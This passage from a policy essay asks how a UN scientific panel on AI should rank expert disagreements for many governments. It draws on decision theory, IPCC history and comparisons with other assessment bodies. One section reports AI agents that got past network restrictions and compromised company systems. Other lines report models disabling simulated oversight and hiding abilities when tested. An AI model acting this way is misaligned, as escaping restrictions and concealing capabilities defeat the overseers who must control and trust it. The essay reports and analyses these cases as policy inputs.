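| X | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

X leads by 7 to 6. If the panel doubles every number for the second government, Y leads by 10 to 8, even though that government would still make the same choices. The panel therefore needs a reason to treat one unit for the first government as equal to one unit for the second, and neither government's behaviour provides one. Amartya Sen proved more generally that measuring the strength of preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's problem unless one can also compare that strength between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains.

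Money works well as a common unit for one client with one budget. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing the value of information in statements such as "Eliminating the uncertainty in factor A has an expected value of 5000 Euro". But if a rich government would pay €10 million to avoid a harm, and a poor one could pay only €1 million to avoid the same harm, a total in euros gives the rich country ten times as much weight.

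Adding up also favours governments that have more decisions to make. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who faces another's problem plus a further, separate decision values information more. A government that regulates both AI developers and AI users will therefore tend to influence the total more than one that regulates only users. (A further option within the same decision can have the opposite effect, as monitoring did for the harm question.)

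A panel can show each outcome separately in a table instead of combining them into one score. *Using decision analysis to support implementation planning in research and practice*, which deals with health programmes, suggests that this may be more useful when people disagree about how to weight the outcomes.

### Fixed standards or advice fitted to the reader

Governments also differ in how much evidence they need before acting. If the evidence puts the probability of serious harm at 40%, licensing is justified when its burden is 10 but not when it is 20. A panel has to decide how sure it must be before it writes "release enables serious harm."

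In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2014), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should apply fixed, high standards of evidence when they address a varied audience. He accepts the view that scientists should demand less evidence for a claim when wrongly staying silent would do more damage than wrongly making it, but only when they advise a known audience, such as a regulator. He rejects it for publications that anyone may read. Even if only British, American and French policymakers read a review of how pesticides affect bees, he writes, its authors would struggle to balance the consequences of error for three different farming systems.

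Fixed standards let readers know how well supported a claim is without investigating it themselves. If scientists in one country set their standards to suit its own policymakers, policymakers elsewhere would have to work out whether the findings were good enough for them. John thinks the standards should also be high, because almost everyone should accept a claim that is extremely unlikely to be false, whatever their interests. For example, the governments with burdens of 10 and 20 could both act on a finding that serious harm is 95% likely.

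The drawback is that the panel would often have to say nothing. John quotes a British environment minister who said his government voted against an EU-wide ban on certain pesticides because the scientific evidence didn't support one. The minister had probably confused "not proven" with "not well enough established for policy". John concludes that scientists sometimes have a duty to speak out about claims that justify action by some people but not everyone. An AI panel could often do this by reporting the probability of 40% and letting each government apply its own threshold. But John warns that people tend to hear "extremely likely" as "yes" and "unclear" as "no".

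Wendy Parker and Greg Lusk, also philosophers, propose in *Incorporating user values into climate services* (2019) that scientists who provide climate information should ask which errors a user most wants to avoid, and fit their advice to the answer. Lusk (2020), in *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View*, imagines a water manager planning for Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. Several rainfall projections are available and nobody knows which is most accurate. Because running out of water would be disastrous, the scientists choose the projection with the most frequent droughts instead of averaging all the projections.

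Under the proposal, scientists may use the user's values only to settle choices that the evidence leaves open, and they must disclose how they used them. Lusk also discusses only services tailored to a particular client. *Climate Services*, Parker and Lusk's account of their project, calls worries about objectivity "largely misplaced". That seems right for a single client, since the scientists have to choose some projection and the evidence doesn't favour any of them.

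John and the two philosophers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because all three allow an adviser to consider the values of a known client. The conflict is sharper for a report with many readers. Lusk describes a debate in which one group uses a worst-case projection to argue for a deeper water intake, another uses an average to argue for investment in farming, and a third uses a best case to argue for cutting emissions. He thinks all three studies can help the debate if each group declares its values. The participants can compare these studies, but a panel that printed only one projection would impose one group's values on everybody. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, calls this sort of mismatch "epistemic risk misalignment".

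John has the better argument for findings that every government will read. Tailoring also depends on how well users can explain what they need. *The importance of accounting for stakeholder values, power relationships and language* (Maraun, Bojovic and colleagues, 2026) argues that these three influences affect one another and that scientists can't treat them separately. A large ministry with experienced negotiators will probably find it easier to tell a panel which errors it fears than a small one whose officials work in a second language.

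However, John's argument is about when to state a finding, not which disagreement should come first. Better evidence can lead nearly every government to accept a claim, but it can't make a disagreement relevant to a government whose decisions don't depend on it. The closest equivalent to a high standard would be to prioritize disagreements that are cruxes for nearly every government.

### Cruxes that many governments share

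Defenders of crux-focused reports can reply that governments have enough cruxes in common for this to work. The licensing example shows how that could happen. These five governments differ only in how much of a burden licensing would impose:

| Burden of licensing | Best choice now | Value of settling the harm question | Value of settling the severity question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | License | 3 | 0 |
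| 10 | License | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | Do not license | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | Do not license | 6 | 0 |
| 50 | Do not license | 0 | 0 |

The harm question is a crux for four of the five governments, and none would gain more from an answer to the severity question. A panel could therefore put the harm question first without comparing the governments' scales or asking them to agree on a policy. But this result is more likely when the governments differ in only one number. The government that could monitor but not license would have much less reason to care about the harm question.

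Whether safety tests predict how AI models behave in use is a realistic candidate for a shared crux. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could then hide dangerous abilities. The answer could change what one government requires of developers, what another buys for its hospitals and whether a third allows a foreign chatbot in its schools. This is plausible, but it does not yet show that the three governments share a crux.

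To find out which disagreements governments share, researchers could ask officials to list their options before seeing the panel's list, then say what they would choose under each possible answer. A disagreement would count as shared if the answer changed the choice for most governments, including governments in different regions and at different income levels. The sample would have to include some of the 118 countries outside the main discussions. Asking officials which subjects they consider important would not be enough, because nearly all of them would probably mention jobs.

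The questions would also have to be specific. "Do safety tests work?" might look like a shared crux even if one government needed to know about tests in English and another about tests in Amharic. Officials may conceal their real options or misjudge what they would do, so researchers should check whether governments changed their policies once a disagreement was settled.

Nobody appears to have published such a survey as of early December 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's work on AI risk, sceptics and concerned participants mostly found different questions informative, which is some reason for caution. But both groups were forecasting a catastrophe, and governments with very different forecasts may still face the same choice.

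## Decisions that governments have not yet faced

Even a good survey of governments' options covers only the choices they face when they answer it. Officials use assessments for years, often for decisions that nobody was considering when the experts wrote. If a panel leaves out a disagreement because no current choice depends on it, a government that faces a different choice three years later won't find that disagreement in the report. This would be a problem even if every government had the same aims and the panel had listed their options fairly.

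### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem named after the mathematician David Blackwell provides a way to compare two reports without knowing which decisions are coming. One report is *at least as informative* as another if it lets people do at least as well in every possible decision. According to the theorem, this is true exactly when someone could produce the second report from the first by discarding some of its content or scrambling it at random.

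If source B can be produced by degrading source A, anyone who has A can degrade it and then act as she would have with B, so having A can't leave her worse off. It is harder to prove that if B can't be produced this way, B is more useful than A for at least one decision. Blackwell (1951) proved the first claim in full in *Comparison of Experiments*, but the second only for questions with two possible answers. He completed the proof in 1953, according to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*.

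The lecture includes a numerical example that fits the licensing decision. Suppose a trial of open-weight models can come out red, amber or green. If release enables serious harm, the chances are 60% for red, 30% for amber and 10% for green. If it doesn't, they are 10%, 30% and 60%. A laboratory then degrades the trial by tossing a coin whenever the result is amber, and reporting red for heads and green for tails. A government that starts with a 40% probability of serious harm would face these expected costs:

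| Burden of licensing | No trial | Degraded trial | Full trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a burden of 10, the government should license after an amber result, but half the time the coin flip changes amber to green, and the government then drops its licences. With a burden of 50, the government would not license after any result, so both trials are worthless. The degraded trial is never better than the other, whatever the burden.

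If reading took no time or effort, a comprehensive catalogue would serve every decision at least as well as a crux-focused report, provided it contained everything in the report and marked the cruxes. A reader could reproduce the report by deleting the other entries. Without the marks, the catalogue would lack the panel's judgement about which disagreements are cruxes. Two short lists often can't be ranked this way. Nobody could produce a list of disputes about jobs by removing information from a list of disputes about open-weight models, or the other way round, so each list is more useful for some decision.

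However, the theorem guarantees only that a catalogue of all expert views is never worse than a list of cruxes, and it covers every conceivable decision, including many that no government will ever face. If the decisions of the 2030s resemble this year's, a catalogue may be barely more useful than a good list of cruxes.

### When reading takes effort

The theorem also assumes that readers can ignore material without effort. If a long catalogue takes too much effort to read, some readers will never open it, although putting the cruxes first avoids most of that loss.

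Withholding information can improve a reader's decision even when she is free to skip whatever she likes. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who cares only about how well a reader decides, while the reader also cares about the effort of learning. They prove that disclosing everything is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the reader may learn about an easy one and neglect a harder one that would improve her decision more. If the adviser withholds information about the easy issue, the reader may study the harder one because it is the only way to learn anything.

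*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam on statements that are true, false or uncertain. If paying attention takes the student moderate effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false statements as uncertain. If it takes somewhat more effort, she should emphasise only the positive or only the negative side of some uncertain ones. The student then scores better than if she had told him everything.

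An assessment panel could hardly copy this teacher, because doing so would mean misdescribing the evidence. Leaving out a distracting dispute is less serious, but the adviser in these models knows what the reader has to decide and chooses what to withhold accordingly. A panel that doesn't know the decision can't tell which disputes would distract its readers. Because attention takes effort, a panel can justify leaving out disagreements when it knows what its readers are deciding, but this reasoning offers little help with later decisions.

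Readers in these models would also never ask for the shorter version, because the full one lets them study the same things if they choose. Withholding information helps only by the adviser's standard. That standard may still be the right one for a panel, because citizens bear most of the harm from a minister's mistakes.

A different danger of long reports is that a panel that wants a particular outcome could hide an awkward dispute among 400 others. In the model in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), a single provider of information may deliberately overload a decision-maker to conceal something from her.

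### When licensing becomes cheaper

A panel that tested disagreements one at a time would record both the harm question and the severity question as irrelevant to the government with a licensing burden of 50. If a software tool automated most of the paperwork two years later and cut the burden to 20, both questions would become cruxes, worth 10 and 2 respectively.

An official can redo the test in a few minutes if the old report mentions the two disputes and the burden the panel assumed. Otherwise, she first has to discover that the disputes exist. The panel could have helped by publishing the burdens at which its verdict would change. The harm question becomes a crux once the burden falls below 45, and the severity question once it falls below 24. But such thresholds only cover changes in numbers the panel had already included in its calculation, so they wouldn't have helped with an option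 nobody had thought of, such as monitoring.

### The 2007 sea-level range

In 2007 the IPCC published a range for sea-level rise that left out a possibility scientists were actively debating, that ice sheets might start to slide into the sea much faster. Its *Summary for Policymakers* projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The heading above these figures said they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The *Summary* stated that published research gave no basis for including the full effects. It added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in line with temperature, but it could not rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

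Opinion on this had shifted within a few years. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 2001 report had judged it very unlikely that a rapid response of the ice sheets would speed up sea-level rise this century. Newer observations from Greenland and Antarctica had reopened the question. In early 2002, for example, a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up.

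In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. In extracts printed by Grist, an environmental magazine, they noted that the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. They also wrote that caveats in the IPCC's chapters were often cryptic in its summaries, or lost entirely, and that where models failed, the IPCC could have used other methods, including structured surveys of experts about the long term.

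In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Susan Solomon and others who wrote the assessment objected that this account was misleading and pointed to the written qualifications in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers notice numbers in a prominent table but often ignore qualifications, and that people frequently cited the 59 cm figure without any. Both sides had a point, because the IPCC had disclosed the exclusion in the table, but a busy reader who wanted one number would still have taken away 59 cm.

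The IPCC left out rapid ice flow because it lacked published evidence, not because it thought the subject irrelevant to policy, so the case does not directly test crux-focused reports. But it does show that the importance of an omission depends on who uses the report. In the warmest scenario, including the scaled-up ice flow described in the IPCC's full chapter would have raised the top of the range of projected sea-level rise from 59 cm to about 76 cm. A government deciding how fast to cut emissions might have chosen the same policy on either figure, but a city deciding whether to build a sea wall for 60 cm of rise or 80 cm might have chosen differently.

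By 2010 several broader assessments had concluded that seas could rise by more than a metre by 2100. One was by the Dutch Delta Commission, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists. Many poorer coastal countries probably could not have afforded to commission their own assessment, as the Netherlands did.

A planner who opened the full chapter in 2007 would have found more than the headline range. The chapter said that the recent acceleration in ice flow might persist, fade away or grow as temperatures rose, and stressed that the likelihood of each couldn't be estimated. The planner needed to know roughly how many experts expected a metre or more of sea-level rise, but the chapter's projections didn't include a survey of their views.

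Oppenheimer and colleagues also draw a parallel with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists based their projections of ozone depletion mainly on reactions between gases. In 1985, researchers reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica, which those projections did not include. The projections had left out reactions that most researchers had discounted years earlier. Some scientists had worried about these reactions, but assessments generally understated the uncertainty until the hole appeared. A comprehensive catalogue of expert views would have included this minority concern, while a panel looking only for decision-changing disagreements in 1980 could easily have dropped it.

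### The 1.5 °C target

In the climate negotiations, governments changed the decision itself. At Paris in December 2015, they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2014 assessment contained little about the lower target. Its authors had told delegates in Berlin that only two studies had produced scenarios with the lowest greenhouse gas levels. Governments therefore asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which came out in October 2018, almost three years after they had set the target.

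A comprehensive catalogue of expert views would not have helped much in 2014, because most of the research had not been done. Modellers had concentrated on 2°C, and there was little disagreement to record about pathways that hardly anyone had studied. It could have noted the gap prominently, which might have led somebody to fund the work earlier.

The decision could also have been anticipated, at least in part. Small island states had campaigned for a 1.5°C limit for years, and in 2010 governments had agreed to review whether to adopt it. A panel would probably have heard about this several years before Paris if it had asked small governments which decisions they hoped to bring about, but would have missed it if it had asked only what the largest emitters were considering.

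### The AI agents incident of 2026

Decisions about AI can change within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratories, but they typically made basic mistakes or got caught when they behaved this way, and agents still consistently failed on longer tasks. A panel that applied the crux test that month could reasonably have left out much of the dispute about loss of control, since few governments had a policy that depended on it.

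Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past restrictions on their network access. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the Panel notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

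The incident doesn't prove the February judgement wrong, because Bengio and colleagues were writing about cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people stopped these agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more broadly in its press release, as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An official who reads both documents without noticing that their definitions differ may think the experts changed their minds more than they did.

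Several disagreements became more relevant to decisions after the incident, including one about its cause. The Panel's press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation, but says the graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Better-isolated test environments would help in both cases, so a government can decide whether to require them without knowing which explanation matters more. It does need to know when deciding whether to regulate training as well, because rules on training would add a burden for little benefit if neglect explains nearly everything.

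Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the Panel's emphasis on the models. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do, and people who give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce norms weakly should expect harmful shortcuts. They argue that corporate liability is already sufficient grounds for action and doesn't rely on contested claims about catastrophe. If they are right, a government can hold companies responsible without first settling the experts' disagreement over human extinction.

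That seems right for harms a company can afford to pay for. But the Panel, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, warns that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. If so, the threat of a lawsuit will deter companies too little, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. A government choosing between liability alone and rules that apply before harm occurs therefore needs to know how bad the outcomes could be, which makes the dispute about catastrophe a crux again.

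The Panel drew on AI agents' written reasoning when it described the agents as having "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues object that this text only reflects which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context, and that readers shouldn't infer intentions from it. The dispute may have seemed purely philosophical in February, but it will matter to a regulator if some developers want to rely on monitoring such text as a safeguard. The regulator will then need to know how well the text predicts what an agent will do, though it won't have to decide whether the agent has intentions.

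The incident also means that a small state with no AI developers, which couldn't regulate training at OpenAI, may soon have to choose whether to join an international scheme for reporting AI incidents. The Panel observes that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Other high-risk industries already use incident reporting. The state's choice could depend on whether one company's failures help to predict another's.

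Officials were better prepared for these questions because Bengio and colleagues had recorded the dispute in February and explained its sources. Some of the experts who thought catastrophe implausible expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The summer's events bear directly on that expectation, but less on the claim that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Without the February account, officials would have found it harder to tell which part of the sceptics' case the incident tested.

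### Do frequent updates make omissions cheap?

Defenders of crux-focused reports can reply that a panel needn't record every disagreement in advance, because it can add one when a decision comes to depend on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has planned for such updates, promising to add thematic briefs to its preliminary report through the year. In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended a similar approach for climate science. They wanted more short, focused reports from small groups, perhaps competing teams, and thought full assessments might be needed no more than once a decade.

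The September brief is good evidence for this reply. The Panel released it within three months of the events, as an advance unedited version that it can replace while keeping earlier versions available. The brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, also acknowledges that some experts dismiss extreme outcomes as highly unlikely, a view the Panel had omitted in July.

The Panel could work quickly because much of the material already existed. Both companies had disclosed what happened, METR had investigated independently, and researchers had been publishing on misaligned agents for years. A panel can restore a disagreement quickly if the experts on each side have published their arguments and still hold them. The report on 1.5°C took far longer, partly because scientists first had to do much of the research.

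Whether three months is quick enough depends on the decision. A parliament that spends a year on a law can wait that long for a brief, but a ministry may have only a week to decide whether to suspend an AI product. Waiting is especially risky if a government might do something irreversible in the meantime, such as allowing the release of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

Updates also repair only the omissions that somebody notices. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident over many others for its first brief. Presumably it was partly because the incident was in the news. If a software tool cut the burden of licensing from 50 to 20, no headline would alert the panel that an old dispute had become a crux. An official who had never read about the dispute wouldn't know to ask for an update.

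No update can recover what experts believed before an event. In October 2026, a researcher could still ask experts how likely they had thought such an incident was, but they already knew it had happened. If an expert says she expected it, nobody can check unless she said so beforehand. If the IPCC had surveyed glaciologists in 2007, governments could now compare their estimates with almost 20 years of observations. Some of those glaciologists will have retired or died, and the others can't reliably remember what probability they would have given.

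A missing record can also delay research. Suppose the losses in the licensing example recur every year. Once the burden has fallen to 20, the government loses an expected 10 for each year the harm question stays open. If mentioning the dispute earlier would have brought the research forward by two years, the omission led to a loss of 20, as much as a year of licensing. Most omitted disputes won't matter this much. But even if only one in a hundred does, mentioning a dispute is worth 0.2 on average. That is 1% of a country's annual licensing burden, and far more than the burden of writing a paragraph. This estimate assumes that researchers would have acted on the mention, and often they wouldn't.

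The reply therefore works best for published disputes and slow decisions, and worst for forecasts and unpublished opinions, which also take fairly little effort to collect at the time. When panel members discuss a dispute and decide to leave it out, they could record who holds each view and how likely each side thinks its view is to be right. That record would provide the main benefit of a permanent register of views.

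## Whether a panel may rank disagreements for many governments

A panel that records every serious dispute still has to decide which ones governments will read about first. Even if it ranks disagreements accurately by their relevance to decisions, governments can ask what entitles 40 scientists, or a single chair, to set that order for them. This is a question about legitimacy, so better evidence about AI won't settle it.

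### Legitimacy, credibility and relevance

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues, argues that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when it is credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are sound, and salient if it is relevant to choices that people face. It is legitimate if people regard the process behind it as unbiased and as fair to their different values and interests.

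Advice can be credible and relevant without being legitimate. Suppose the Dutch government hires excellent economists to rank disputes about AI by their importance to the Netherlands, and a UN panel then publishes the list as guidance for all governments. The economists' work is sound and useful to the Dutch government, but Kenya's government could reasonably ask why Dutch priorities come first.

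Cash and colleagues treat legitimacy as a matter of perception. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Ruling, for them, includes making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. Assessment panels don't do this, so they need only a weaker right, to rank disagreements by importance on behalf of the governments they serve. Whether governments accept a ranking doesn't settle whether the panel had the right to make it, because they might accept one that a donor had quietly dictated or ignore one that a panel had reached by a faultless procedure.

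Scientists sometimes use the word "legitimate" differently. Bommasani, who proposes that the AI conference NeurIPS build scientific consensus on policy, calls a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. A conference of 16,000 people could meet both conditions and still have no standing to say which of Kenya's decisions matter most.

### The argument against ranking

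The argument that a panel may not rank disagreements has two premises:

1. Ranking disagreements by their relevance to decisions requires value judgements about whose decisions count, and for how much.
2. A scientific panel has no authority to make those judgements for states.
3. A panel therefore may not rank disagreements.

The premise about value judgements is mostly right, but a panel can sometimes rank disagreements without weighing one government against another. None of the five governments with different licensing burdens would gain more from the severity question than from the harm question, so a panel can put the harm question first.

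The exception no longer holds once two governments need different things. Suppose the government with a burden of 50, for which the harm question is worth nothing, would gain 4 from learning whether English safety tests carry over to its own language. The other four would gain nothing from that answer, but a total of 25 from settling the harm question. Putting the harm question first may well be sensible, but a panel that does so is making a judgement about fairness, because this order favours four governments over one and the totals mean little unless a unit of benefit is equally important in every country.

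The UN Panel needs more authority to rank disagreements for governments than a newspaper editor needs to rank the news, though much less than a legislature needs to pass laws. Ministers can read a report in any order, but a ministry with two analysts will probably study whatever the Panel puts on its first pages. Editors rank the news without asking anyone's permission, but their readers can easily buy another paper. Oweke writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that no equivalent institution could replace the Panel if it failed to command authority.

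Governments have given the Panel some discretion over what it reports. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they asked for an annual summary report and let the Panel issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". Writing a summary requires selection, so they must have expected the Panel to select. But they didn't specify whose decisions should guide the selection, and permission to choose topics doesn't obviously include permission to decide that one country's choices matter more than another's.

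Even if both premises were true, a panel couldn't follow the conclusion, because every report ranks disputes in some way. Some dispute has to come first, and some will get more space than others. Alphabetical order wouldn't help much, since the UN has six official languages and the order could be different in each. Random order wouldn't favor any dispute, but a minister who reads only part of the list could miss every disagreement that would change her decision. A panel can only choose whether to order disputes for a reason and whether to tell readers that reason.

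The UN Panel already ranks some issues above others. Its July report singles out one governance shift as the most urgent. A speaker presenting the report repeated this point to journalists at the United Nations' *Noon Briefing by Stéphane Dujarric, Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), and said the report's "strongest directional claim" was in the section on human rights and democracy.

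An opponent of ranking can reply that an accidental order is less harmful than a declared one, which is partly true. A reader who finds a dispute on page 60 of an ordinary report learns little about its importance, but if the panel has said that it sorts disputes by relevance to decisions, she will infer that this one can wait. A mistaken ranking therefore does more damage when the panel declares it, but it is also easier to correct, because governments can see the panel's reasons and dispute them. Tucker and colleagues want this kind of openness from the UN Panel.

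The argument therefore entitles governments to an explanation of the ranking and some way to contest it, but it doesn't justify a ban on ranking. Other international panels have had to work out how much say governments should get.

### How four other bodies choose their questions

The climate, biodiversity, food-safety and ozone bodies all let governments choose the questions, but they differ in how they do it:

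| Body | Who chooses the questions | Who can object | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (IPCC) | Experts draft an outline and member governments approve it | Any member government | Six to seven years per cycle |
| Biodiversity (IPBES) | Governments and treaty bodies send requests, and member governments choose among them | Any member government | About three years per assessment |
| Food safety (Codex) | Committees of government delegates | Any member government, though a majority can outvote it | Usually several years from request to standard |
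| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | The treaty's parties, at their annual meetings | Any party | Four years for full assessments, often a year or less for single questions |

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting that prepares an outline, according to the panel's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013). Governments use the outline's approval to add questions that matter to them. Some delegates come from weather services and others from foreign ministries, so their requests can be scientific, political or both.

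Reaching agreement can be slow. Bose (2025), in *IPCC*, reports that governments meeting in Hangzhou, China, approved the outlines for the next reports on climate impacts and on mitigation only after intense negotiations, and failed to agree on an outline for a report on measuring carbon removal. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), delegates at the next session still had reservations about a volume on taking carbon dioxide directly out of seas and other waters, questioning whether the techniques would be effective, legal and safe for the environment. The compromise depended on agreeing to hold an expert meeting on the subject.

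Some governments also object to tying a report closely to a decision. When IPCC members discussed a special report for the global stocktake, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement, India warned that such a targeted report might be policy-prescriptive, according to Third World Network (2024). A panel that ranked AI disputes by how much they affect particular decisions should expect the same complaint.

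The IPCC uses a different test, scientific support, to decide which disagreements to report. Its *Principles and Procedures* tell lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support". Review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments, must ensure that reports adequately reflect genuine controversies (IPCC, 2024). If governments can't reach consensus on accepting or approving a report, they explain their differing views and can have them recorded, according to a copy of the IPCC's principles in a US Environmental Protection Agency document (EPA, 2016). Governments choose the topics, but none of these rules mentions relevance to a decision.

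Under this arrangement, the IPCC loses some independence at the end of the process, when governments can delete material from a summary, as they did in Berlin in 2014.

IPBES, which assesses research on biodiversity, comes closest to ranking by relevance to decisions. Under a procedure from 2013, governments and the bodies of biodiversity treaties send in requests, and other organisations may make suggestions. A scientific panel of 25, five from each UN region, and officers elected by governments then prioritise the requests. They consider how urgent each request is, which policies it would inform, whether enough research exists and what the work would cost. The member governments make the final choice.

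IPBES experts rank requests for assessments by published criteria, and governments can accept or change the ranking. But the requests are for whole assessments, not the disagreements within them. Governments also approve IPBES summaries, so it faces the same pressure as the IPCC. Three years is also a long time to wait for an answer about AI. A government that had asked in late 2023 how well AI agents perform would be getting its answer about now, and most of the evidence would describe models that few people still use.

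The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up to write international food standards, deals with value judgements more directly. Under its working principles, the government delegates who decide on standards ("risk managers") set a *risk assessment policy* before the scientists start work, after consulting them and other interested parties. The policy guides the scientists on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how much meat to assume people eat. For years, the experts who assess residues of veterinary drugs assumed a daily diet that included 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver, 50 grams of kidney and 50 grams of fat. Hardly anyone eats that much offal every day, so limits that are safe for someone who does will protect nearly everyone.

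Codex risk managers can also ask the scientists to compare particular policy options. An AI panel could use the same method so that it does not have to invent the options itself. The scientists keep control of their findings but lose some freedom to choose their assumptions.

Agreeing on these rules in advance doesn't end disputes about values. In July 2012, Codex members voted on limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. The expert committee had proposed levels it considered safe, but the European Union, China and others opposed them. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

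The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, control the membership and terms of reference of its assessment panels. They suggest areas of focus for the full assessments and ask the panels narrower questions in between, such as whether a country needs an exemption for a banned pesticide. The technology and economics panel's terms of reference bar it from recommending policy and require its reports to reflect minority views appropriately. Governments don't approve the panels' text line by line, so they have little chance to remove an unwelcome finding. But some of the technology and economics panel's experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals, so that panel is more independent of governments than of industry.

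The ozone panels also have the advantage of advising parties to a treaty that lists substances and dates for phasing them out, so a dispute about when a substitute will be ready bears on a decision the parties all make together. UN members have no comparable list of joint decisions about AI.

In all four bodies, governments can choose questions before they know the answers. This makes it harder to choose questions that suit a known result, though governments can often guess the answers. An AI panel could likewise set its ranking rules before anyone sees which disagreements rank highest.

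### Why nobody can authorise the UN Panel's ranking

Negotiators considered other structures for the UN Panel on AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a March 2025 draft with two committees, one of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and one of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. The paper proposed giving the 40 seats to member states instead, as on the state-run councils that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. This committee, the Advisory Council, could have amended the annual report by a two-thirds majority. The experts would have followed a norm of including all credible positions.

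A council like this could have approved or rewritten a ranking of disagreements, and 153 UN members would have had no seat on it at any given time. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea. By June, the negotiating draft from the United Nations (2025) had a single panel of 40 people serving in their personal capacity, and the final resolution kept that design.

Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments disagreed over how independent the Panel should be from them. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its administration and governance, and a greater say in nominating experts. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. The Panel has no plenary to write its rules, unlike the IPCC and IPBES, so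 its co-chairs and vice-chairs, at most five people, have to write them.

The Panel's independence protects its findings. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Editing and drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance, though UN University employs them. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres told the members they were to be independent of the UN as well.

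Nobody outside the Panel can approve its priorities. If it ranks the dispute about jobs above the one about languages, no government has agreed to that order or has a formal way to object. The co-chairs hear governments' views at the General Assembly but don't have to act on them.

The Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This is compatible with the members' promise to accept no instructions if governments only ask questions and leave the answers to the Panel, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly do with their own assessment panels.

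The resolution also creates an opportunity in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, in New York, are to hold consultations among governments on "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Their conclusions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel. A list of priority areas is much vaguer than a list of decisions, but the co-chairs could ask each government for both. The timing is risky because governments may also decide at that review whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. Panel members who want the Panel to survive will have a reason not to rank disputes in an order that annoys many governments.

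### The vote on the Panel's members

Governments had created the Panel by consensus but did not appoint its members unanimously. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a recorded vote in February 2026. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 61% of the UN's 193 members therefore voted in favor. Another 72 cast no recorded vote, which is poor evidence of either support or opposition.

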